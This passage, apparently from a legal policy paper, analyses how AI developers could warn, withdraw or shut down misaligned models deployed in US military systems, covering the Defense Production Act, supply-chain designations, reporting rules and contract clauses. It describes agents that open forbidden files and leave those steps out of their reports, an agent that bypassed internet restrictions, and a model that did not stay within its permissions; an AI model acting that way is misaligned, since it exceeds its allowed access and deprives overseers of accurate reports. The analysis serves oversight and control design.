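Hegseth raised the Act at the February 24 meeting. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, he warned that the Pentagon might declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without Anthropic's usage limits. The government did not dispute her account. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) criticizes the Pentagon for abandoning a coherent strategy for acquiring rights in AI systems and turning to threats and punishment.

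Hegseth chose the designation instead three days later, so no court has decided how far the Act goes. Lin thought the threat undermined the government's case, because Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential days before he declared it a danger. It would be strange to demand more copies of a model while believing that its maker might tamper with them, though the two positions aren't completely contradictory, since an army can depend on a product and still distrust its maker.

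### Whether the Act could compel continued service or retraining

The government would have a fairly strong case for compelling Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. The statute lets the President direct an order to anyone "capable" of filling it, and Anthropic clearly is, since it already sells the model.

It is less clear whether the government could use the same order to remove Anthropic's usage limits. The Act's priority regulations let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment." Anthropic could point out that its policy for the Pentagon had always included the two remaining limits. The government could reply that this policy differed from the one for ordinary customers, so its terms were negotiable. The government could also rely on a separate part of the Act that lets the President allocate goods and services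 on whatever conditions the President thinks necessary. Presidents have rarely used that part since the Cold War, and it was meant mainly to share out scarce supplies.

If Anthropic had trained a model to refuse a task, removing a limit from the contract wouldn't change the model. The Pentagon would need Anthropic to train a different one, which is harder to compel. The regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform. Anthropic could argue that it has never sold Claude without safety training, so the Pentagon would be ordering it to create a new product.

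The government's best reply is that Anthropic already trains special versions of Claude for national security customers, so a version with fewer restrictions might be just another custom order. This argument is stronger if the change is small, and would be much weaker if Anthropic had to rewrite the principles that guide the whole model and repeat months of testing.

Anthropic could also claim that an order to retrain Claude would violate the First Amendment because it would force the company to write a different constitution for Claude and train Claude on it. The government would answer that it was specifying a tool for its own use and that nobody would mistake the model's answers for Anthropic's opinions. Courts have not settled how free speech law applies to training a model, so either side could win.

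Forced retraining would also be hard to supervise. A judge can check whether a factory has delivered 500 engines, but would have trouble telling whether reluctant researchers had done their best work. The Pentagon might end up with a worse model or one it trusted even less.

The Act is more worrying when a developer wants to withdraw a model because it is misaligned. If Anthropic withdrew a faulty version from all its customers, it could argue that it no longer supplied that version. That argument would be weaker if it still sold the same version to banks. The Pentagon wouldn't need an order to keep running a copy it already had. But if OpenAI hosted a model for the Pentagon as a cloud service and wanted to suspend it, a priority order could require OpenAI to keep the service running.

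Under 50 U.S.C. § 4557, a developer would not be liable for damages that result from complying with an order under the Defense Production Act. But the government might not cover the developer's own losses. In the 1960s, the government used the Act to order Agent Orange, a herbicide, from chemical companies, which later paid to settle lawsuits by Vietnam veterans. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to reimburse two of those companies.

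### The Pentagon's case for undivided control

The Pentagon has a strong argument for refusing to let a developer decide when its model works. A commander has to know before an operation begins whether each piece of equipment will function. The crew of an air defense system that uses a model to tell incoming missiles from decoys may have less than a minute to respond. Even a small chance that the model will refuse or shut down could require them to have a second system ready every time.

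Government officials are more accountable for military decisions than Anthropic's executives, whom nobody elected. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a secretary of defense or refuse to fund an operation. Anthropic's executives also don't see the intelligence behind an operation, so they could sincerely believe they were preventing a disaster while causing a worse one. Amodei himself wrote in February that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions."

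The danger grows with the number of suppliers. A weapon might rely on one company's model for images, another's for language and a third's for planning. If each company could stop its model for its own reasons, the military would have to satisfy all of them before it could depend on the weapon. An enemy could also steal any means of shutting off a model from outside.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin's decision gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Michael wrote that "warfighters will sleep better" knowing that no company could interfere in the chain of command.

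Judges are also poorly placed to measure these risks. The government told the D.C. Circuit that deference should be "at its apex" for predictions about national security, according to Law & Crime, a legal news site. The court had shown some sympathy for this view in April, when it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets vital AI technology during a war.

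This argument is most persuasive against a shutdown that the developer controls alone, and much weaker against a developer that reports a fault to the Pentagon and lets officials decide. A misaligned model also threatens the reliability that commanders need, so refusing every safeguard could leave them with less control over their own equipment.

### Whether a shutdown mechanism would count as manipulation

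No court has decided whether building a shutdown mechanism into a model would make its developer a supply chain risk, so any answer must be inferred from the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. The question would arise, for example, if Anthropic delivered a version of Claude with a program that stopped the model whenever a monitor detected signs of misalignment, using a threshold Anthropic had set.

On the majority's reading, the Pentagon could probably exclude Anthropic for a program that stops its model, because the program would change how the product operates and sometimes deny it to users. Good intentions wouldn't help, and neither would telling the Pentagon about the program, since Anthropic was open about Claude's restrictions and still lost. Stopping the whole model during a battle would disrupt an operation more than refusing one type of request.

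The best argument against exclusion is that the majority was worried about uncertainty. The Pentagon didn't know whether Claude's training would interfere with an operation, and it had failed to agree with Anthropic on the limits. If the Pentagon had asked for the shutdown program, tested it and approved the threshold, it would know what the model would do. It would also be odd to treat a supplier as a threat for following the department's own principle that AI be "governable."

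A developer could also rely on the requirement that no less intrusive measure be reasonably available. The Pentagon could refuse to accept that version or ask the company to remove the program, and either would be far less drastic than excluding all the company's products. But this argument might fail too, since the majority let Hegseth choose a complete break instead of reviewing individual systems.

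Whether the definition fits would probably depend most on who controls the shutoff mechanism. It would fit almost perfectly if Anthropic could trigger the mechanism remotely, but badly if only government officials could, because the developer couldn't then use it to deny them anything. An automatic shutoff falls somewhere in between, because the developer has no role during the operation but has decided in advance when the model should stop.

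Lin reads § 3252 as requiring an adversary, and a company that openly included a shutoff switch for safety reasons would not look like one. So even if Anthropic controlled such a switch, the government might not be able to use § 3252 to exclude the company. This gives developers little protection, because the government could use § 4713 instead.

### Whether withdrawing a model would count

Anthropic might also withdraw a faulty model without a built-in mechanism for doing so. It could refuse to deliver the next version, end a license or ask Palantir to stop using the current version. Here, too, the consequences under § 4713 can only be inferred.

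The government could first cite the statute's text, which covers manipulation of a product's "distribution," "maintenance" and "retirement" as well as its design. A developer that ended support for a model during a war would be affecting its maintenance and perhaps denying its use. Since motive is irrelevant under the majority's reading, a real safety concern wouldn't be a defense. The Pentagon could add that it has no reliable way to tell a technical withdrawal from a political one, especially if the company had recently criticized an operation.

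The developer's best answer is that refusing to sell a product isn't manipulating it. The majority objected to restrictions inside a product the Pentagon was already using, and a company that openly stops supplying a product hides nothing in it. Even Thayer, who supports the Pentagon's position, accepts that a company may "decline its business." If declining to supply were manipulation, any manufacturer that discontinued a product could be a national security threat.

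Excluding the developer might also do nothing to protect national security. If Anthropic had already stopped supplying a faulty version, a ban would only keep the replacement out of the Pentagon too, so the government would find it harder to argue that exclusion is necessary. It could still argue that a supplier that stopped once might stop again, and a court that defers to such predictions might accept that.

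The developer's argument seems stronger for refusing to deliver a new model than for trying to disable one in use. A refusal leaves the Pentagon with what it already has. If Palantir turned off Claude at the developer's request, commanders would lose a tool they were relying on. A prime contractor that complied with such a request might also risk designation, since § 4713 applies to "any person."

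A developer that already plans to leave the defense market has less to lose from a designation than one that wants to withdraw a single faulty version and keep selling others. Although the designation wouldn't turn off the faulty copy, the second developer could lose its remaining government business and customers who use its models in their own defense work.

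## A developer warns the government that its deployed model is misaligned

A developer that can't switch off a delivered model, or get a court to order it off, has to persuade someone in the government or at the prime contractor to switch it off. Almost nobody who receives a warning has to act on it, and the federal reporting rules that look relevant mostly don't require the developer to send one.

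Warning the government is safer for the developer than withdrawing the model. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), President Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system they depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval." He also directed them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. A developer that reports a flaw and lets officials decide what to do complies with this policy.

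### Who can receive a warning

A developer with a direct contract would normally write to the contracting officer. The officer may know little about the model and could take days to find the people who run it. The authorizing official can do much more, but on a classified system the developer may not know who that is and may have to ask the contracting officer or the prime contractor.

| Recipient | What the recipient can do | Duty after a warning |
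|---|---|---|
| Contracting officer | Demand a repair or replacement, or end the contract | None to stop the model; must issue a decision only on a formal claim |
| Authorizing official | Revoke or restrict permission to run the model | None to revoke; must judge whether the risk is acceptable |
| Prime contractor | Turn off the functions that use the model | Whatever its contracts require |
| Inspector general | Investigate, then report to the agency's head and Congress | Must report a problem that the inspector general considers particularly serious or flagrant |
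| Congressional committees | Ask questions, demand documents, hold hearings, cut funding | None |

A letter can still put pressure on an authorizing official. Once a written warning is on file, the official can't claim later that nobody knew, and an investigator can ask why the model kept running. A phone call is faster but leaves much less of a record, so a developer should call and also send a letter.

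Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, can't order anyone to stop a model, and they can usually decline to pursue a tip. But the Inspector General Act requires an inspector general who finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem to report it immediately to the agency's head, who then has seven days to send the report to Congress.

Employees of companies that work for intelligence agencies can also report what the law calls an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. This includes a serious problem in an intelligence activity that involves classified information, and a model that hides what it does could well qualify. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the agency's head or the Director of National Intelligence, depending on where the employee filed it, has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.

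That timetable is firmer than any other channel's, but it only gets the warning to Congress, and it has failed before. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president after the Justice Department advised that it wasn't an "urgent concern". Congress received the complaint about three weeks late.

Congressional committees can put pressure on officials, but they can't order a model off a network without legislation. Individual members have even less power. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), for example, asked the department to identify its legal authority for restricting two Anthropic models that June, but it couldn't lift the restriction.

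### Why the reporting rules mostly don't apply

The Pentagon's standard clause on cyber incidents, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), requires a contractor to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it. The clause defines an incident as actions taken through computer networks that compromise a system, or that harm or could harm the system or the information on it. An AI agent's copying of files without permission could fit that definition.

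But the clause mainly covers unclassified systems that hold sensitive defense information and are owned by a contractor or run for one. Classified networks fall outside that category. The clause also applies when an incident affects a contractor's ability to provide support that the government has designated operationally critical, such as airlift, but few AI contracts are likely to carry that designation. If the developer found the flaw only in its own laboratory, there may have been no incident on any defense system.

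The clause could still help indirectly. If the same model misbehaved on a prime contractor's unclassified network, the contractor might have to report it within 72 hours and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. That could give officials evidence about the classified copy, if someone noticed that both networks ran the same model.

The industrial security rules in 32 CFR Part 117 also require companies with a facility clearance, which Anthropic obtained, to report the loss or suspected compromise of classified information, signs of espionage or sabotage, and significant weaknesses in equipment and software that protect classified material. Cleared defense contractors must immediately report cyber incidents on certain of their own classified systems. An accidental training flaw in a model that summarizes reports wouldn't trigger the rules on sabotage or security weaknesses,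 because the flaw isn't deliberate and the model isn't security software. If the model had leaked classified files, the duty to report would most likely fall on the prime contractor or cloud operator, since the developer can't see the logs.

The government's clause on defective products, *52.246-26 Reporting Nonconforming Items* (2024), describes the problem better. Its definition of a "critical nonconformance" includes a defect likely to prevent an agency from performing a vital mission. A contractor has 60 days to report such a defect in a common item to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program, a shared database that helps buyers avoid bad parts. The contractor must notify the contracting officer in writing only if an item is counterfeit.

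The duty covers items the contractor bought for the government, so it fits Palantir buying a model from Anthropic better than Anthropic selling its own. Even Palantir wouldn't have to report a defect in a non-counterfeit item if it could confirm that the maker had released the item to only one customer.

These details rarely matter for AI models because of an exception for commercial products. As of March 2026, *46.317 Reporting Nonconforming Items* barred contracting officers from using the clause when they bought commercial products or services under the FAR's usual commercial procedures. A prime contractor must also leave the clause out of its subcontracts for commercial products. A developer selling a commercial model therefore has no duty under this clause to report a dangerous defect. Even if the clause applied, its sixty-day reporting deadline would be far too long for a model that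 was misleading analysts.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

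One kind of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it appeared in a test designed to bring it out. A developer might still have to report hidden actions it discovered during routine testing.

The catastrophe must also be very large, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a flaw affected only a military command's reports, the developer's lawyers could plausibly conclude that no duty applied.

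New York's RAISE Act has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. Neither state can order the Pentagon to shut off a model. California's office can pass reports to the federal government, though a developer could also write to the Pentagon directly.

Trump's June memorandum could lead to a better rule. It gave the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for classified networks, and the White House budget office 90 days to issue a policy on AI in those systems, including reporting requirements. Trump defined "AI incident response" broadly enough to include unintentional faults, but did not use the term in the memorandum's instructions. A requirement for agencies to report to each other would help somewhat, but a developer needs an office that must receive its warning and respond by a deadline.

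### Employees who report a fault

An employee may find a flaw that their company would rather not disclose. Under 10 U.S.C. § 4701, a defense contractor or subcontractor may not fire, demote or otherwise punish an employee for reporting information that the employee reasonably believes shows certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include gross mismanagement of a Pentagon contract, a violation of law related to one, and a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

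An engineer who learned that a model was sending false target reports would have a strong claim to this protection. One who noticed a slight bias in routine summaries might not, because "substantial and specific danger" is a demanding standard. That engineer might have a stronger claim by showing that the company knowingly delivered a model that didn't meet the terms of its contract.

Legal protection also depends on who receives the report. The law covers reports to members of Congress, inspectors general, law enforcement, Pentagon employees who oversee the contract, and managers at the company whose job includes dealing with misconduct, among others. An authorizing official oversees a system's risk and may have no role in the contract, so an engineer who writes only to that official may not be protected. Copying in the contracting officer or the inspector general would make the engineer's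 position much safer.

If the company retaliates, the employee can complain to the inspector general within three years. The inspector general must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous or otherwise doesn't qualify, and normally has 180 days to report. The agency head then has 30 days to decide whether to order a remedy, such as giving the employee the job back. The company can't defend itself by saying a Pentagon official asked for the punishment, unless the official had the authority to require it.

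The statute doesn't cover contractors' employees who report on an intelligence agency's activities or who found the problem while working for such an agency. A separate law, 50 U.S.C. § 3234, protects many of them, but again only if they use approved channels. Neither law lets an employee give classified information to a reporter.

Both laws protect people from reprisals at work, but they don't stop the government from punishing the company. A developer might worry about that more after the designation of Anthropic, though an accurate technical warning is far less likely to provoke officials than a public argument about how the military uses AI.

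### A hypothetical warning, hour by hour

Suppose a developer has supplied a model to a military command through a prime contractor. The command runs it as an agent on a Secret network, where it searches files, queries databases and writes a report listing each step it took. In a routine test, the developer's own copy of the model opened a forbidden file in 10 of 2,000 tasks and left that step out of its reports. The developer's researchers confirm the result at 2 p.m. on a Friday.

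The schedule below assumes that people respond quickly. Only the 15-day limit comes from a law.

| Time | What happens | Who may say no | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0, Friday 2 p.m. | Researchers confirm the flaw | A manager who wants more tests | Assumption |
| Hour 4 | Executives and lawyers approve a written warning | Either group | Assumption |
| Hour 5 | The developer phones and writes to the prime contractor, the contracting officer and the authorizing official's office | Nobody, but whoever answers may leave it until Monday | Assumption |
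| Hour 9 | The prime contractor takes away the agent's tools | The contractor, or the command as its customer | Assumption |
| Hour 24 | Security staff confirm that the command has the same version and start checking its logs | The system owner | Assumption |
| Day 3, Monday 2 p.m. | The authorizing official revokes permission to run the model | The official or a superior | Assumption; the Pentagon's rules set no deadline |
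| Day 3, Monday 4 p.m. | The cloud operator stops the endpoint on the account owner's instructions | The account owner, or the operator if the contract doesn't cover it | Assumption |
| Day 15 | A report to California falls due, if SB 53 applies | The developer's lawyers, who may decide that it doesn't | SB 53 |
| Day 60 | A replacement model is ready to start the government's tests | The testers or the cloud operator | Assumption |

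On this schedule, the agent loses its tools at 11 p.m. on Friday and the model stops on Monday afternoon, 74 hours after the researchers confirmed the flaw. Removing the tools early matters most, because the agent can't open forbidden files without them. If removing them had to wait for the official, the agent could keep opening those files all weekend.

The developer can write a useful warning without knowing anything classified. It can send the test instructions, the records of the 10 failures and a list of conditions that seem to trigger them. It should also send a cryptographic hash of the faulty file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. The command can compare this with the hash of its own copy.

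A hash mismatch wouldn't prove that the command's copy was safe, because the prime contractor may have trained the model further, which would change the hash but might leave the flaw in place. The command would then have to run the developer's tests on the adapted version. Moving the test files onto the Secret network through its guarded entry points might take another day, though that is also an assumption.

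A letter that links the flaw to a particular command's operations could be classified, though a description of the flaw based on the developer's own copy of the model might not be. The developer should therefore keep the technical evidence separate and have cleared staff deliver anything that mentions the operations. It also needs to avoid telling potential attackers how to trigger the behavior.

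### What the command can check

The command's best evidence is a record that the agent didn't write. Each database normally keeps its own log of who opened which file, and security staff can compare those logs with the agent's reports to find steps the reports leave out. If the agent's reports are the only record, staff can't make this comparison, and the command should assume that it can't tell what the agent has done.

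Finding nothing in a small sample would be weak reassurance. The agent hid an action in 1 of every 200 test tasks. If it did so equally often in real work, and each task were independent, the staff would have about a 22 percent chance (0.995^300) of missing the problem after checking 300 tasks. They would need to check about 600 to reduce that chance to 5 percent. The flaw might also appear much more or less often in real work than it did in the tests.

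Staff shouldn't ask the model under investigation to search the logs or summarize the developer's warning. A military command that already uses the model to sort incoming documents could do this by accident. An agent with access to staff email might also read the warning, so staff should disconnect it from email before discussing the investigation by email.

Before anyone deletes the faulty model, investigators should copy the model file, its standing instructions and the relevant logs. They may also need to review reports that the model helped write, because stopping the endpoint prevents new hidden actions but doesn't correct a decision that a commander has already made based on a false report.

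### When someone refuses to act

The prime contractor could be the first to refuse, because its contract may promise the command a working agent and, on a Friday night, nobody at the command may have authority to approve a change. It could instead ask the command to stop using the agent voluntarily, which wouldn't require a contract change. Users might agree if told exactly what to avoid, but a request to "be careful" would probably achieve little.

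The command could also have a good reason to refuse, such as an operation that would become more dangerous without the agent. In that case the authorizing official might let the agent run only without tools, or only with a person approving each action in advance. Checking the agent's reports afterward wouldn't be enough, because the flaw is that the agent leaves things out of them.

If the official still refused on Monday, the developer could write to the official's superiors, the component's chief information officer and the Pentagon's inspector general. It might wait until day 7 to contact congressional committees, to give the department time to respond. This wait is an assumption, and a flaw that could get people killed would justify contacting the committees sooner. None of these recipients would have to stop the model by a particular date.

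At an intelligence agency, an employee of the contractor could file an urgent concern on day 7. If the inspector general found it credible and everyone used the full time allowed, the committees would receive it on day 28. The agency could lawfully keep running the model during those three weeks and afterward.

### How a warning led to the June withdrawal

The government can respond within days when a warning reaches officials who want to act. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on June 9, 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*. Amazon told the Commerce Department about a jailbreak, a way to get past the model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI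 Safety Playbook*.

The administration first asked Anthropic to pause releasing its latest models, without success, one official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two authorities Lutnick cited. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, 15 CFR § 744.22(b), lets the department tell a company that it needs a license when an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

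According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and shut off every customer because it had no practical way to block only foreigners at short notice. Lutnick hadn't ordered it to cut off Americans. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and it thought the jailbreak revealed nothing that other public models couldn't find.

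The legal basis was doubtful. The department often uses private letters like this one to restrict sales to particular buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called this letter's breadth unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argued that people who use a model online never receive its weights, so giving them access may not be an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23.

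The letter affected at least one agency that does classified work. Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, according to two anonymous sources in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One said the agency might still have access to earlier versions under previous arrangements. Those versions may have been on the agency's own machines, while Anthropic provided Mythos 5 as a service. In May, The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* described a planned contract for Mythos on the agency's classified networks, but neither article establishes where each version ran.

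On June 26 Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to about 100 approved US agencies and companies, but the Pentagon and NSA still had not signed off three days later, according to Capacity (2026). Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that he withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards.

Amazon got the government to act within days of the launch, on evidence that Anthropic disputed. But the Commerce Department was restricting foreigners' access to a service that Anthropic controlled. The same letter would do very little about a misaligned copy on a classified network that only cleared Americans use.

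### What OpenAI paused in September

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training after a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time safety concerns had led the company to pause any part of its AI development.

The next pause affected inference, which means running a model to get answers, as well as training. On September 20, an agent got around internet restrictions during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause "inference with tool-use (defined broadly) for our most capable models." This wording could cover an agent doing work for a customer.

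A few days later, OpenAI shelved its planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions. Shelving a release prevents new deployments but doesn't remove a model that customers already have.

OpenAI's quoted statement about the September pause doesn't distinguish government users from anyone else, so it doesn't show whether any OpenAI model on the Pentagon's classified network lost its tools. That would depend on which models the Pentagon was running and whether OpenAI counted them among its most capable.

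If the pause did extend to the classified network, OpenAI's cleared staff would probably have needed the Pentagon's permission to carry it out. OpenAI could pause its own research on a Friday night without asking anyone, but a military agent with the same flaw might keep its access to tools until an official was available to approve the pause.

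## Agreeing a shutdown right before the model is delivered

A developer's warning would carry more weight if the agency had agreed in advance how it would respond to one. The best time to get that agreement is before delivery, while the developer still has the only copy of the model. The two sides could put it in the system's authorization, the contract or the license, or Congress could write it into law. Which of these they use matters mainly because it determines who decides whether to shut the model off, and two honest people can disagree about that even with the same evidence.

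### Why it matters who decides

Let p be the chance that a warning is true, L the loss from running the model if it is misaligned, and C the loss from an outage. Leaving the model on has an expected loss of pL, so stopping it is worthwhile when pL is greater than C.

Suppose p is 10 percent, based on the evidence, and the agency and the developer both think an outage would cost $1 million. They disagree only about how much damage a misaligned model would do. All the numbers are illustrative.

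| | Agency | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an outage (C) | $1 million | $1 million |
| Loss if the model is misaligned (L) | $5 million | $50 million |
| Expected loss from leaving it on (pL) | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| Decision | Keep it on | Stop it |
| Chance of misalignment that would justify stopping | Above 20 percent | Above 2 percent |

When a warning is between 2 and 20 percent likely to be true, the developer would shut the model off and the agency would keep it running, so the outcome depends on which of them decides.

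Either side's estimates could be wrong. The agency may leave out the harm to other agencies that read its reports, or overestimate how many mistakes its analysts will catch. The developer can't see what an outage would interrupt. If an operation depended on the model and shutting it off would actually cost $10 million, a shutdown would be a mistake even using the developer's own estimate of L.

The Pentagon's stated policy leans toward keeping models on. Its AI Acceleration Strategy, which Lawfare quotes, states that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." This statement is about how quickly to adopt AI, not about any particular faulty model, but an official who takes it seriously will probably set L low or C high.

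Six arrangements could give a warning some binding force:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Trigger | Does current law allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review deadline in the authorization | Authorizing official | Developer's certified notice | Yes |
| Contract clause suspending some uses | Developer starts the suspension; agency ends it | Developer's certified notice | Probably, if the agency agrees |
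| License that runs out | Developer and agency, at each renewal | A date | Mostly, but the copy can keep running |
| Cleared developer staff | The agency, or the staff within limits it sets | Something the staff notice | Yes, with the agency's written permission |
| Binding government evaluator | The evaluator | A failed test | The Secretary could order it for the Pentagon |
| Recall law | An official whom Congress names | A finding that the model is defective | Congress would have to pass one |

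### A deadline for the authorizing official

An authorizing official can already attach conditions to a system's permission to run. For example, if a developer certifies that the deployed version of a model is misaligned, the conditions could require the system's owner to take away the model's tools within four hours and the official to decide within 72 hours whether the model keeps running. If the official missed the deadline, the permission would end.

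Because of that last sentence, an official can't keep the model on by ignoring the notice. The model turns off unless the official signs a decision to keep it on.

A deadline can also settle the disagreement in the example, because it forces someone to run a test. Suppose a two-day test catches 90 percent of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound ones. If 1,000 warnings each have a 10 percent chance of being true, the test would flag about 90 of the 100 misaligned models and 45 of the 900 sound ones. A flagged model would therefore have about a 67 percent chance of being misaligned, and both the agency and the developer would stop it. Both would leave on a model that passed, since its chance of being misaligned would be about 1 percent. Real tests may do much worse, especially on a model that hides its flaw.

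The official could defeat the condition's purpose by accepting the risk in one line, so the condition should require written reasons and the results of the developer's tests. A developer could abuse the condition by sending notices about trivial faults, or by sending one just before an operation it disliked. That would be harder if a named executive had to sign the notice and attach tests that the agency can repeat. Even with both safeguards, a superior could still order the official to drop the condition.

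The House has considered something similar for the whole Pentagon. A May 2026 draft of the annual defense policy law, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Its definition of a vulnerability includes a systemic problem that could cause "unauthorized or unintended behavior," so it would probably cover a flaw that the developer had found only in its own laboratory.

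Under the draft, a Pentagon official would decide whether each report needed a response from the whole department, one program or a local office. For a department-wide problem, the department would need a written plan to correct it and proof that any fixes in the plan were in place "before continued operational use." That comes close to requiring the department to stop using a faulty model until someone has dealt with the fault.

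The draft has two large gaps. The official could put a report in the program category, where restrictions on the model are optional. The rule also requires proof of mitigation measures "if any," so a plan with no fixes might satisfy it.

The department couldn't take adverse contract action against a contractor for a good-faith report "alone." This might reassure a developer that remembers what happened to Anthropic, but officials could avoid this limit by citing the report together with another complaint.

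The House passed its defense policy bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, and the bill included a reporting program, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Members may have changed the details since May. Eight days before the House vote, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, and Congress was still working on it on December 1.

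### Suspending some uses until the agency answers

Besides setting a deadline, a contract could require the agency to stop certain uses as soon as the notice arrives. For example, the agency might agree not to run the model as an agent, or use it to help choose targets, until the contracting officer and the authorizing official had replied in writing. Routine uses would continue. The suspension might also end automatically after seven days, so that a lost email couldn't disable a system for months.

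This gives the developer real power, but only briefly and only over the listed uses. It could still abuse that power by certifying a weak suspicion during an operation it opposed. The contract could discourage this by making the developer pay for an outage if it had no reasonable basis for its notice. But if the payment were too large, the developer might not report a flaw it wasn't sure of.

The agency's own staff would carry out the suspension, so the developer would never stop performing the contract. This should reduce the conflict with the duty to keep working during a dispute. The clause would also be hard to call manipulation under § 4713, since the Pentagon would control the shutdown. No court has tested either argument. If the agency ignored the clause, the developer could expect money at most.

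Two Senate bills would put part of this arrangement into contracts. In June 2026 Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. It would require developers of advanced models to report thefts and tampering to the Pentagon within 72 hours, and "deceptive behavior" or "unauthorized autonomous action" within seven days. The Pentagon would have to add these requirements to existing contracts within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

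The clause would require a developer to warn the under secretary for research and engineering, but it wouldn't require anyone to respond to the warning. Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic, holds that office. The Secretary would then have to pass the report to several recipients, including the contracting officer, the chief information officer and Cyber Command, and notify Congress within seven days. The list doesn't include the authorizing official, who can revoke the model's permission. Congress could greatly improve the bill by adding that official to the list and requiring the affected uses to be suspended until the official replied.

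Gillibrand introduced another bill in October with Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. It would require similar reports from companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). That threshold could leave out a developer that supplies the Pentagon mainly through a prime contractor.

The Pentagon may also be able to write a standard clause without waiting for these bills. Ferraro (2026) explains in *CMMC For AI?* that the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 required the department to develop a security framework for AI and add it to its contracting rules. The framework covers model weights but is mainly about dangers such as poisoned training data, tampering and accidental leaks. A clause on misalignment would fit only if the Pentagon read the NDAA's instructions broadly.

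### A license that runs out

A developer could license each version of a model for a short term, say 90 days, and decline to renew the license if it found a flaw. It would never have to prove a breach or send a notice in the middle of an operation, because everyone would know the end date in advance.

This is the easiest arrangement for a developer to abuse. As the date approached, the developer could demand a higher price or new limits from an agency with no time to switch. The arrangement is also weak when the developer acts in good faith, because the agency's copy would still run. Building the expiry date into the software would stop the model, but the D.C. Circuit could see this as manipulation.

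Congress has already rejected this approach for kinetic missile defense, which physically destroys incoming missiles. Section 1654 of the fiscal 2026 law bars the Pentagon from buying it as a subscription. In *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, Toh (2025) connects the ban to proposals from SpaceX and other companies, and to fears that contractors could shut such systems off arbitrarily. He criticizes Congress for leaving out other systems, such as Maven, which Palantir owns and licenses to the Army. A short license for a model inside Maven therefore seems to remain lawful.

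Civilian buyers have also tried to rule out a supplier's right to shut down a model. GSA's March draft clause on AI would have given the government an irrevocable license, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). GSA narrowed the license in later drafts, but the attempt shows that the government is reluctant to accept software that a supplier can take back.

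It would be better for the government's own permission to expire. Under Gillibrand's June bill, Congress's special approval of an autonomous weapon would expire after three years, and the Secretary could ask for another approval only after certifying that the weapon had stayed within its approved limits.

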